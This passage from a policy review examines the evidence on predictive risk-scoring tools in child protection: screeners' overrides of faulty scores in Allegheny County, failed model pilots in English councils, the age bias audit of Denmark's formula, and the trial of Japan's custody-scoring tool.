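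Staff used their own judgement as well as the score. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals that the software had scored too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' judgement, because investigators do not see the score.

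The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff investigated 66% of all flagged referrals but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, and concluded that people override wrong flags even when they need a supervisor's approval. But only about 41 referrals were flagged by mistake, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. In the later paper, the same researchers noted that staff investigated wrongly flagged referrals more often than unflagged ones, and that these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. They took this as a hint of automation bias, though the numbers were too small to confirm it.

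Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance in 14,475 referrals. They compared referrals with the same shown score and similar recorded characteristics. When the shown score was too low, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was correct. When it was too high, their likelihood of investigating was lower by less than 4 points. Staff may find it harder to spot a score that is too high, or they may prefer making an unnecessary visit to missing a child who needs help. Either way, human checking gives less protection to families whose scores are too high.

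### Why staff could correct the score, and whether experience mattered

Screeners had information that the faulty score lacked. They had heard or read the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records themselves.

The software showed screeners a score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether an explanation would have helped. A screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with a long case file might have reported the error, but screeners given a neat summary might also have stopped opening the file.

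Cheng and Chouldechova also tested whether staff who had never worked without a score would do as well as those who had, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They sorted 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, 16 juniors, who started after it, and 49 temporary or occasional staff.

Decisions on referrals handled by juniors followed the score slightly more closely than decisions on those handled by seniors. Each extra point on the score shown was associated with a rise in the chance of investigation of 1.1 percentage points for juniors' referrals and 0.8 for seniors'. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the difference is about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. Seniors' referrals were also more likely to be investigated at any given score, though supervisors may have given seniors the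 harder cases.

Screeners' experience made no detectable difference to whether they caught under-scored referrals. An under-score raised the chance of investigation by about 14 or 15 percentage points in all three experience groups. This is encouraging for an agency with high staff turnover, but the junior screeners had worked beside experienced colleagues and under supervisors who made the final decision. The result does not show what would happen once nobody in the office remembered working without a score.

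### Learning to read and doubt the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's hotline office. Most knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. They remembered learning how to run it, but not learning which data it used or how it weighed them. The county had deliberately withheld these details because the tool's designers feared that staff would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

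Call screeners placed informal bets on a score before running the tool and discussed surprising results with each other. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records affected the score. The screeners became fairly good at guessing scores but were still often surprised.

When staff overrode the score, they usually relied on details of the call. In one case they attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and closed the referral. In another, the score was low, but staff sent the referral for investigation because the caller had raised concerns about a visiting relative who was not in the model's data. Screeners also discounted high scores that seemed to result from repeated reports by feuding parents.

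Some of these judgements directly contradict the model. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same team's research, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model counts such records because they help predict removal on average. The worker may well have been right about that family, but the interviews cannot show how often workers are right to make such exceptions.

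### Two comparisons of the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the same research team (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that sent every referral with a score of 15 or more for investigation and closed the rest. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 under the staff's decisions.

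Just before the team presented the paper, county employees warned that one of its data fields was unreliable and supplied a better file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with the new file. The score-based rule would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

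The main finding still held with the new file, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first analysis, which judged decisions by later removals and re-referrals, the rule was more accurate than the staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With the new file, the staff were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and the team withdrew any claim about which was better.

The 17.9-point gap probably overstates the difference between the rule and the staff. A cut-off of 15 produced nearly the largest gap of any cut-off the team tried. On the corrected data, it would also have sent 58% of children for investigation, whereas staff sent about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the total number of investigations constant. The gap was still 15 points under the score alone, compared with 9 under staff decisions.

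Staff narrowed the gap by closing more of the Black children's referrals that the rule would have investigated, and investigating more of the white children's referrals that it would have closed. In interviews, nine of the 13 told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families with long public records too high and those without too low. One worker wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a visit would achieve nothing. Five caseworkers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they never considered race. One supervisor described the narrower gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place in July 2021, when the county was using a later version of the model, so they can only suggest why staff decided as they did in 2016 to 2018.

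These results are compatible with the narrowing that Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute to the tool, because they compared its results with staff decisions before the launch, not with the score alone. The table compares the gaps between Black and other children in the share investigated, in percentage points.

| Study | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
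| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

If staff had simply compromised between their earlier judgement and the score, the gap would have widened. If it narrowed instead, the score must have changed some decisions more than others. The high-risk default, to which Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the effect, may explain this if it led staff to investigate high-scoring white families they would previously have turned away, while staff remained free to discount the score in other cases.

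Both studies that tested whether staff reduce the score's racial gap found that they do, so that claim is more secure than the claim that the tool reduces the staff's gap. The three estimates of how much the tool reduced the staff's gap range from zero to 3.3 points. They differ in the years they cover, whether they count children or referrals, and which group they compare with Black children. Other changes at the hotline could also affect any before-and-after comparison. A randomised trial avoids that problem. In one from another county, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), access to a score reduced the racial gap among low-scoring children.

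The fault also distorted one common test of bias. While it lasted, referrals about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than those about white children with the same displayed score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that this difference almost disappeared once they accounted for the errors, because the software had more often underestimated risk for Black families and overestimated it for white families. A narrower gap is not necessarily fairer, because if one group of children is in greater danger, equal rates would leave some of them without help. None of these studies could measure danger directly.

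### Errors that staff cannot see

The fault was unusually easy to work around because the family history missing from the score was still available on another screen. Many other errors affect both the score and the records. If neighbours report poor families more readily, for example, those families will have long lists of referrals, which affect the score and also appear in the file the worker reads. A worker may doubt the list, as some in Pittsburgh did, but has no unbiased record to check it against.

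The same problem applies to removal, the outcome that the model predicts. Several staff told Cheng and colleagues that it was a poor measure of abuse. Some children enter care after a conflict with a parent, and, as one caseworker put it, "we're the only ones that can remove the children". But a screener cannot tell from this general flaw whether a particular score of 17 should have been 12.

The screeners also did not discover the fault. They made sensible decisions on many individual referrals while the software left out more than two-thirds of the flags it should have shown. Perhaps they noticed that some scores looked wrong, or they paid the scores little attention. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated the highest-risk referrals about equally often whether or not the flag appeared, which fits either explanation. Workers who ignore the score avoid its mistakes but also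 get no benefit when it is right.

Decisions matched the score more closely once the fault was gone. In Cheng and Chouldechova's figures for Black and white children, an extra point on the shown score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of investigation during the faulty period and 1.9 percentage points in 2019. Staff may have begun to rely on the score more, or a correct score may have agreed more often with what they could already see. The newer versions of the model also counted the current allegation. If staff were relying on the score more, the results from 2016 to 2018 would be a poor guide to how well they would catch errors later.

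An automated check that reran each week's scores on the stored records and compared them with the scores on screen would probably have exposed the false zeros early. The county cannot run a similar check on the choice of removal as the outcome to predict, because it has no complete record of which children came to harm.

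## England: models built from council records and case notes

Allegheny County's developers left the case notes out of their model, apart from a category for the allegation. What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, built models with four English councils over 18 months and fitted some of the models to the text of social workers' reports and assessments. Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and three colleagues published the results in September 2020. This is the most useful English test of predictive risk models, because the team set a pass mark before the analysis and reported that every model failed it.

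### Eight predictions at real decision points

The councils were in the North West, the South West, the West Midlands and the South East, and supplied between three and seven years of data. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes they wanted to predict. The models predict whether a case will escalate after a point when a social worker has to decide whether, or how far, to intervene. The table condenses the list in CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), a summary for practitioners.

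| Starting point | Event to predict |
|---|---|
| New contact (two predictions) | Protection plan or care, within 6 to 12 months |
| Case closed with no further action | Return within 12 months, leading to a protection plan or care |
| Case closed with no further action | Open case within 12 months, below the level of a plan or care |
| Referral already open | Protection plan, care, adoption or a court order, between 3 months and 2 years after referral |
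| Early help successfully finished | Referral to statutory services within 12 months |
| Assessment signed off (two predictions) | Protection plan in one model, care in the other, within 1 to 12 months |

All eight outcomes are proxies. The two predictions that start from a closed case come closest to what Coston and colleagues think a screener needs, because staff had taken no action on those cases. The predictions that start from a contact mix families the council helped with families it turned away.

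The team built several versions of each model. Some used only structured records, such as dates, codes and previous contacts. Others added text, with names replaced by codes and the words converted into numbers by software. The team fitted some versions only to older cases and tested them on newer ones, as a council would have to do in practice.

### A pass mark of 0.65

Clayton and colleagues judged the models by average precision, which combines precision and recall over every possible cut-off. The model ranks the children from highest to lowest predicted risk. Precision is then calculated at each child who had the outcome, counting only that child and those ranked above, and these figures are averaged. If two children in a list of ten had the outcome and the model ranked them first and fourth, precision would be 1 out of 1 at first place and 2 out of 4 at fourth, so average precision would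 be 0.75.

A model that ranked children at random would score roughly the base rate on a long list. The eight base rates across the four councils ran from 2% to 17%, with seven of them between 2% and 7%, so random ranking would have scored roughly 0.02 to 0.17. The team set the threshold for success at 0.65, which it described as a low benchmark and less than it would want from a model in daily use.

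None of the 24 models reached the threshold. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the team discounted this as an "easy win" because it mostly reflected correct sorting of the many children who were never at risk. The other 14 did not exceed 0.65 even on this easier measure, on which Allegheny's model scored 0.76.

The pass mark, an average precision of 0.65, was demanding, though, and Allegheny's model would probably have missed it too. Its high-risk flag caught 53.7% of the referrals that led to placement, with a precision of 47.6%, and precision normally falls as lower-scored referrals are included. To reach 0.65 overall, the model would have had to average at least 80% precision across the placements it caught, which is unlikely given 47.6% for the flagged group as a whole. The English result is therefore strong evidence that the models could not reliably pick out individual children, but weaker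 evidence that their scores carried no information.

### How many children the models missed

According to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*, the models on average missed four out of every five children who went on to have the outcome (a recall of about 20%), and six in ten of their flags were wrong (a precision of about 40%).

In 1,000 cases with a base rate of 5%, 50 children will later need a protection plan or enter care. A model with those averages would flag 25 children, of whom 10 are among the 50 and 15 are false alarms. The other 40 of the 50 would be among the 975 children it did not flag.

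Of the 25 flags, two in five are right, compared with one in 20 guesses. CYP Now advised practitioners to ask whether predictions are "really any better than guessing", which understates the flags' accuracy a little. For the 975 without a flag, the result is barely informative, because their risk falls only from 5% to 4.1%. The What Works team worried most that a social worker with a nagging doubt about a family might see no flag and let the doubt go.

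People have also misreported the false-alarm figure. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a web page critical of such systems, says the best model wrongly flagged three out of five children who did not need help, which would be 570 children in the example. The correct figure is three out of five of the children it flagged, or 15 children.

### What the text added, and why the models failed

Adding text from case notes improved some predictions and worsened others. Sanders had expected text to help more, since he had found a large gain from it in earlier research in a single borough with the Behavioural Insights Team (the former government "nudge unit").

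He explained that text becomes outdated because the way people write about the same kind of family keeps changing as councils replace their recording systems, adopt new practice models and lose staff. For instance, if a council introduces an assessment template that prompts every worker to comment on domestic abuse, a phrase that once distinguished serious cases will appear in most records. The words that Tupper and colleagues linked to further action in one council could become less predictive in the same way.

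Small datasets also made it harder for councils to build accurate models. England's 632,800 referrals a year, spread over about 150 councils, come to roughly 4,200 each. If 2% to 7% of referrals had the outcome being predicted, an average council would see between 80 and 300 such children a year. Allegheny's developers had 45,801 screened-in records, about a fifth of them followed by placement. Using text makes the problem worse, because every word or phrase is another possible predictor and some will match the outcome by chance.

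The What Works team found that more cases might improve just over half of the models, but that adding older cases was unlikely to help. A single council would therefore need more recent cases, but it can use only the cases it receives. Councils could pool their records, but this would mix different ways of recording cases.

A child's future may also be hard to predict from records. The What Works summary report, which Rights for Children quotes, compared its own results with a research exercise in which 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes from almost 13,000 data points. None succeeded, and the most complex methods did no better than simple ones. If this is the main reason the English models performed poorly, larger files will not fix them, but the pilot results are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the others.

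The team did not claim that machine learning could never work in children's social care. Jenny Coles, then president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, picked up on this and thought the approach might be worth exploring for earlier support. Sanders told Community Care that the onus was now on anyone who says predictive analytics works to "transparently publish how effective their models are". Shafiq, writing as chief executive of the data analytics firm Xantura, replied in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes* that the approach can work in practice. That argument does not replace the recall and precision figures Sanders was asking for.

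The study also polled 129 social workers. The most popular use for predictive tools was identifying families for early help, which only 26% supported, while 34% thought social workers should not use such tools at all. A poll this small could be out by about eight points even if the sample were random, but an error of that size would still leave every use well short of majority support. What Works had already commissioned an ethics review, published in January 2020, which raised doubts about the whole approach.

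Claudia Megele, who chaired the national network of principal children and families social workers, thought councils were spending money on the wrong thing. She wanted them to automate chronologies of a family's history and the routing of court orders and protection plans to the right people.

### Predicting who gets Early Help

In *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*, Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023) studied a question closer to everyday triage. They tried to predict which of three decisions Leicestershire County Council's locality teams had made about each child: Early Help support, a lesser action such as a holiday scheme or a referral elsewhere, or no action. Early Help is support that councils offer families whose difficulties fall short of child protection.

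They started with 15,976 records of children assessed between April 2019 and August 2022, then dropped the tenth with the most missing data, which left 14,360. The inputs were almost entirely about education: absence, exclusions, changes of school, free school meals, special educational needs, and a measure of how poor the neighbourhood is. The inputs included no case notes or social care history. The team fitted a separate yes-or-no model for each decision, compared more than a dozen methods, and tested the best on 4,308 held-back records.

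| Decision predicted | Share of children | AUC | Recall | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Help support | 33% | 0.63 | 83% | 38% | 72% |
| Some action | 57% | 0.60 | 81% | 61% | 75% |
| No action | 10% | 0.56 | 63% | 12% | 54% |

The final column is calculated from the others and affects how to read the recall figures. The Early Help model finds 83% of the children who got support because it flags 72% of all children. Its precision is 38%, compared with 33% if it flagged every child.

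The researchers chose this trade-off because they considered a missed child the more serious error. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the same method caught only 16% of the children who received support, with a precision of 50%. This is similar to the What Works results, where few children were flagged and many were missed. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raised recall to 82% and cut precision to 38%. The AUC is 0.63 at any cut-off, which is weak.

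#### The bias analysis

Lima Neto and colleagues tested for bias by comparing false negative rates, the share of children receiving a service whom the model did not flag for it. For Early Help support, the rate was 19% for girls and 16% for boys, and it ranged from 13% to 22% across five bands of neighbourhood poverty. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and they concluded that the model was not biased by gender or neighbourhood poverty. That conclusion is generous, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. They also reported similar performance by ethnicity, but most groups were so small that they could compare only white children with all others, which could easily hide a problem affecting one minority.

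Among children who had received a service, the "some action" model missed 38% of those under seven and a half, 21% of those between seven and a half and twelve and a half, and 3% of older children. It also missed 36% of children with low school attendance four years earlier, against 12% of the rest. These two gaps may largely overlap, because a six-year-old would not have been in school four years earlier.

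The researchers then tried two standard corrections. Setting different cut-offs for different groups narrowed the gaps by making the model worse for everybody, with false negative rates rising by more than 30 percentage points in every group. Refitting the model under a fairness constraint worked better, raising recall from 80% to 85% while precision slipped from 61% to 59%. Neither correction helped the "no action" model; both raised its false negative rate in every group.

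#### Past allocation is a poor measure of need

All of these figures measure agreement with the council's own decisions. The paper describes the children who were given Early Help as having "required" it and those turned away as not requiring it. The records cannot show this, because a place depends on what the team noticed and probably also on how many places it had that month. As with removals in Allegheny, a model fitted to such decisions copies the staff's oversights, and the test counts them as correct.

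The bias analysis has the same limitation. Similar false negative rates for girls and boys mean that the model reproduces staff decisions roughly equally well for both. The rates could be just as similar if staff had been giving girls too little support.

A model of past decisions might still prompt a triage worker to take a second look at a decision that differs from what colleagues usually do with similar children. It would have to reproduce colleagues' decisions much better than this one does, and even then a disagreement would not show whether the worker or the colleagues were right. To learn which children need support, researchers would have to follow similar children who did and did not receive it, ideally with places allocated by lottery when there are too few for everyone.

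The paper suggests placing the model's output beside the referral notes as extra information for triage, and it rejects letting AI drive referrals or allocation, "certainly at this stage". It also raises the possibility of finding children who need help but have not been referred. The study excluded 23,420 young people who had never been referred for assessment, so there is no evidence yet that the model would work on them. The model also scores children individually, whereas Early Help goes to whole families.

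### Which councils use scores, and which have stopped

Hackney, in east London, bought an Early Help Profiling System from Xantura and dropped it in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". Apolitical, a website for public servants, had earlier described the company's model, which Thurrock also trialled, as around 80% accurate, but that figure means little without knowing how common the predicted outcome was.

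Another Xantura product, OneView, joins up records from across a council. EY, the consultancy that helped develop it with the London borough of Barking and Dagenham, said it aimed to flag problems six to nine months before a crisis. But in a statement published by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), the council said its experience so far had centred on sharing data between departments, and described predicting who might need early support as a future use. Newton, which markets OneView, says more than twenty councils and health partnerships use it, but Newton's examples include homelessness and falls among older people, so the figure doesn't show how many use it to score children.

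Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the councils using predictive models. The Department for Education said in its March 2026 call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, that it had "limited information" on what councils were doing. Councils may answer "no" when asked about predictive analytics because they class the work as "data matching" or run it outside children's services. *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare*, a briefing paper covering developments up to 2025, argues that authorities increasingly see prediction as the answer to scarce resources.

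Some councils use the same kinds of records without scoring anyone. The University of Oxford's *Turning data into decisions* describes how Oxfordshire mapped need by area to decide where to put family hubs. A mistake in that mapping would put a hub in a less useful place, but it would not label a family.

### The July 2026 survey

The fullest recent evidence comes from the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a survey carried out with the Department for Education. Staff from 110 of 151 English authorities responded between 13 November and 14 December 2025, mostly senior people in data, digital or performance roles.

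Of these authorities, 79% said that their children's services used AI. Of the 87 that did, 95% had Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, 53% had Magic Notes, a product for social workers that transcribes conversations and drafts records, and 10% used Minute, the government's own transcription tool. Only 4% of all respondents had an AI strategy specific to children's services, though 74% had guidance for staff.

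Hardly any of this is prediction. The association's definition of AI covered predictive systems, but the tools on its list were chatbots, assistants and transcription products, and it asked no direct question about risk scores. One authority named Xantura among its data systems. Nine chose a description of their technology that mentioned predictive or AI analytics, and 11 chose a description of their services in which such analytics support decisions. These figures don't show how many councils score families, because each description covered several things and respondents who fell between two levels were instructed to pick the higher. "Predictive analytics" could equally mean forecasting how many foster placements the council will need next year.

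The survey could also have missed some users. Sixteen authorities ticked "other" for their AI tools. London boroughs, where much of the early experimentation took place, had a response rate of 63%, compared with 81% for the counties.

The answers on data help to explain why a council might hesitate. Only 49% of authorities record a child's NHS number in all social care cases, and 28% do so in early help, so staff often have to guess which records in different services belong to the same child. Half named poor data quality as an obstacle to sharing data internally, and 71% receive safeguarding files from partners as email attachments. A third have staff who use statistical analysis, and only about half of those authorities consider the staff well trained in it. Allegheny, by contrast, already had a Data Warehouse of linked records when it introduced its risk score.

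Transcription tools and risk scores need different evidence. A social worker who was in the room can compare a drafted note with what the parent said and correct it that afternoon. No one can check a predicted protection plan until months later, and by then the council's response may have changed the result. The What Works failure therefore has no bearing on whether Magic Notes works well. Transcription tools may affect future predictive models, though, because notes drafted by software will read differently from those social workers used to type, adding another change to the text the models use.

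Practitioners' attention has moved in the same direction. Between June and October 2026, Social Finance, a non-profit consultancy, ran meetings on AI for the department with hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. Its report, *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026), describes discussions about recording, transcription, software agents for particular tasks, and quality checks. Participants called keeping a "human in the loop" a red line.

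The main official advice for councils that still want to build a predictive tool is the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (April 2024). The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government team, wrote it after What Works and others recommended such guidance. It covers ten stages, from defining the problem to retiring the tool, including an "ethics triage" and testing. On 20 November 2026 the education and health departments added broader guidance for children's and adults' services, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*. Both documents are non-statutory.

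## Denmark and Japan: two tools tested on past cases

Denmark and Japan each developed a working risk-score tool, and child protection staff tested it on cases they had already decided. Neither tool was used on live cases. In Denmark, outside auditors found that scores rose steeply with a child's age. In Japan, the managers who judged the scores thought 41 out of 100 were too low.

### How the Danish formula works

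Danish municipalities must make an initial assessment of every notification of concern, the equivalent of a referral, within 24 hours. They received about 138,000 in 2019, 42% more than in 2015. Inspired by the Allegheny tool, a research team led by Michael Rosholm, an economist at Aarhus University, built Decision Support, a formula that gives each notified child a score from 1 to 10.

The formula is public because three researchers in Copenhagen, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, obtained it through a freedom of information request and printed all of its weights in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024). They also asked for the code and the evaluation results, but the developers declined to share them. The researchers could therefore calculate scores for hypothetical children but could not check scores against what happened to real children.

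The developers fitted the formula to about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They labelled a child as maltreated if a placement outside the home, a "severe" notification or a preventive measure followed within 180 days. Severe notifications concern physical or sexual abuse, a crime committed by the child, or a parent's substance abuse. Preventive measures are a legal category that includes practical help for the family, places in youth clubs and foster care. The auditors could not find out whether the developers had used the whole category. If they had, a child who got a place in a youth club would count as maltreated.

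The developers kept nine of about 300 candidate variables: the child's age, the number of notifications in the past 90 and 180 days, three yes-or-no entries for the severe types of notification, recent interventions, and placements in the past year and the past five years. For each variable, the software calculates the distance from the average in standard deviations and multiplies it by a weight. The age term, for example, is 0.0541 × (age − 9.63) / 4.83. The software adds the nine terms to a constant, 0.1175, and converts the total to a score so that each score covers a tenth of past notifications.

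Each year of age therefore adds 0.011 to the total. A notification in the past 90 days adds 0.044, as much as four years of age, and a report of a parent's substance abuse adds 0.10, as much as nine years. For the seven-year-old with the bruised arm, assuming the family has no history, the formula gives a 9 if staff code the teacher's call as abuse and a 3 or 4 if they code it as something milder. Much of the score therefore depends on how staff code the call.

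The constant also gives the base rate. In a regression of this kind, with every input centred on its average, the constant equals the share of cases with the outcome, here about 12%. The auditors had guessed from public statistics that about 70% of cases would count as maltreatment, which looks far too high. A score of 10 starts at an estimated risk of 24%, twice the average, so a worker who reads it as near-certainty is badly misled.

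### Older children, higher scores

Hansen and colleagues ran invented children through the formula.

| Child | Notification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | None | 1 |
| Newborn | Parent's substance abuse | 6 |
| One-year-old | Physical or sexual abuse | 8 |
| 12-year-old | One, of a milder type | 7 |
| 17-year-old | None | 8 |

The tool would give a 12-year-old truant a higher risk score than a newborn whose parents are addicted. The comparison with the 17-year-old is more striking but matters less, because the tool scores children only after someone has sent a notification about them.

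A real case from the developers' pilot is another example. A social worker rated a two-year-old, referred for suspected neglect, at 9 out of 10, and kept that rating after the tool gave a score of 1. By the auditors' calculation, a two-year-old can score 1 only if every input other than age is zero, so the neglect notification had added nothing to the score. The auditors' simulations, however, count the new notification as a recent one. If the software did not, the newborn in the table would have scored 4 instead of 6.

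Age weighs heavily in the formula, but the auditors found no research showing that age itself raises the risk of maltreatment. They point out that municipalities receive more notifications about older children, while small children may be unable to tell anyone what is happening to them. The formula may still have predicted its own target correctly, since municipalities may respond to notified teenagers with placements and other measures more often than they do to babies, even if neglect is much more dangerous for a baby. The auditors report a rank correlation of 0.97 between age and the number of children in placement, but that count includes children placed years earlier, so it is weak evidence about new notifications.

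In August 2025, Sinatra and Sekara presented the finding to Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, using the example of a 16-year-old shoplifter whom the tool rated above a two-month-old baby, according to *Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara talk at Rigsrevisionen* (2025), a news item from their research group, NERDS.

### Which of the other faults matter

The auditors also point out that the developers standardised the variables before holding back 30% of the records for testing, so information from those records leaked into the model. They cite research in which correcting flaws of this general kind lowered an AUC by up to 0.35. Here only averages and standard deviations leaked, and these would barely differ between all 120,000 records and 70% of them, so the leak probably raised the measured AUC very little. An earlier version of the model had an AUC of about 0.75, close to Allegheny's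 0.76.

The auditors also object that a placement in the past year lowers the score while one in the past five years raises it. But the negative weight is tiny, and a recent placement counts in both periods, so it still raises the score overall.

Their objection to the outcome is much stronger. Social workers decide on placements and preventive measures, and in live use they would see the score, unlike Allegheny's investigators. The score could therefore cause the placements it predicts. Poorer municipalities also use more preventive measures per child, and families that pay privately for the same help leave no record.

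The pilot covered 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring between November 2018 and February 2019. Social workers rated each case, saw the tool's score and could then revise their rating, which they did in 21% of cases. One worker had rated a 16-year-old referred for a crime at 4, saw the tool's score of 10, and moved to 8. This case and that of the two-year-old whose 9 was not changed fit the pattern in Allegheny, where staff corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high, but two cases are weak evidence. The two scales also differed. About half of the workers' final ratings were 5, 6 or 7, while the tool is designed to put equal numbers in every band, so a worker's 5 and the tool's 5 do not mean the same thing.

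Workers told the researchers that they judge both whether the child is safe now and what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help, and a single risk score cannot serve for both judgements.

### The developers' answer

The developers responded mainly by building another model. *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), the project description from the Aarhus research centre TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, came out before the published audit but addresses its main criticism. The new score ranks a child against others in the same age group, and the developers correct it for any remaining skew by age. It predicts one outcome, placement within 12 months. The screen lists the information behind each score so the worker and the family can look for mistakes.

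Ranking within age groups should stop the tool from giving nearly all babies the lowest scores. But a baby and a teenager who both score 6 may then have quite different chances of placement, so the score no longer helps a worker choose which of the two to visit first.

*Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* (Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the new model on 52,649 notifications held back for testing. The model's AUC was 0.86 for placement within 120 days, a shorter period than in the project description. A plain logistic regression reached 0.84, so the developers gave up a formula that anyone can read for a gain of 0.02. Of the notifications that raised no concern at the time but were later followed by a placement, 60% fell in the top fifth of predicted risk, three times what chance would give. This is evidence that the model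 could catch cases staff miss, but without its precision we can't tell how many false alarms it would also raise.

Villumsen and colleagues call placement a "definitely debatable" stand-in for maltreatment. They checked the score against outcomes such as broken bones, school absence and dental health, and all of these worsened as the score rose, even among children who were not later placed. This is better support than the old model had, but many of those outcomes are also linked to poverty. The developers' own analysis found that social workers were less likely to place children from better-off homes than other children at similar risk.

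The team planned a randomised trial but never ran it, because of doubts about whether the law allowed tests on live cases. It used workshops with invented cases instead. *Playing it safe?* (Nirmalarajan and Berg, 2025) explores this method. Ratner and Schrøder studied the controversies around all four Danish attempts to build such models and found that none was ever fully implemented.

### Japan's tick boxes

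In Japan, child consultation centres decide whether to take a child into temporary protective custody, which separates the child from the family for up to two months in principle. In the 2022 fiscal year, they dealt with 214,843 reports of abuse and took children into custody 29,860 times because of abuse. Many caseworkers are new to the job. In *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について*, a briefing on AI and child abuse, Japan's health ministry (2022) hoped that a tool would improve the decisions of inexperienced staff in particular. The briefing also listed as a problem that the AI's assessments might differ from those of veteran caseworkers.

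Japan's government spent about one billion yen on the tool from 2021, according to Kishimoto and Kudo's *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (2025). Developers trained it on about 5,000 records of abuse cases. Staff enter basic facts about the child and the suspected abuser and mark whether each of 91 items applies. The tool gives one score from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and another for the risk that the abuse will recur, along with the five items that contributed most. If staff can tick only a few boxes, the score appears as a wide range.

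Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy, ran the test for the Children and Families Agency in September and October 2024 and reported it in *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025), a study of how the centres should use digital technology. Centres in ten local governments supplied 100 past cases, chosen to cover different kinds of abuse, home circumstances and custody decisions. Staff re-enacted the emergency meeting where they normally decide, agreed on every item, and entered only what the centre had known at the time. Senior managers who regularly make custody decisions then judged the scores.

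| Managers' view | Custody score | Recurrence score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

Sakamaki (2025) reported in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* that the tool was "incorrect in about 60 percent of cases". More exactly, managers accepted the custody score in 37 of 100 cases. Nobody compared the scores with later harm or tested how often two managers would agree about the same case.

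### What the form could not record

The managers' reasons are more informative than the totals. The form had no box for some facts. Staff could not record that a baby had lost weight from neglect unless the loss passed a set medical threshold, or that a mother who had not known she was pregnant had given birth in the toilet at home. Nor could they record that a child was frightened of a parent but had not asked for protection, that a child's development was behind for their age, or that a parent was overcontrolling. The form also left out most of what makes a child safer, such as a grandmother who could take the child in, which helps to explain some of the scores that were too high.

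For other facts, staff could tick a box but not record how serious the problem was. The bruised seven-year-old would get the same tick for one light graze as for a mass of old and new bruises. A single minor report from years ago counted the same as a series of similar reports that were getting worse. Staff could record that a child did not want to go home, but not how desperate the child was.

Caseworkers write these details in their notes. The research institute concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would not fix the tool unless its inputs changed, and adding boxes would lengthen a form that staff already found too slow for the most urgent cases. Staff found the workload manageable for other cases. Their main worry was that a misleading score would give junior colleagues, whom the tool was meant to help, a wrong first impression of a case.

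The expert panel set three conditions for a national launch: reasonably accurate scores, no low scores for high-risk cases, and a form quick enough to use. It allowed no exceptions to the second condition, which no statistical model or experienced staff member could meet. Staff would always make the final decision, but centres across the country would use the score in different ways, so the panel wanted it to be accurate on its own, without relying on human checking to make up for a weak score.

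The agency postponed the launch, as the panel recommended. It next planned software that transcribes and summarises interviews, and later models that learn from free text. In January 2026 the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) invited bids for work that included nationwide AI tools for the centres.

### Agreement, prediction and use

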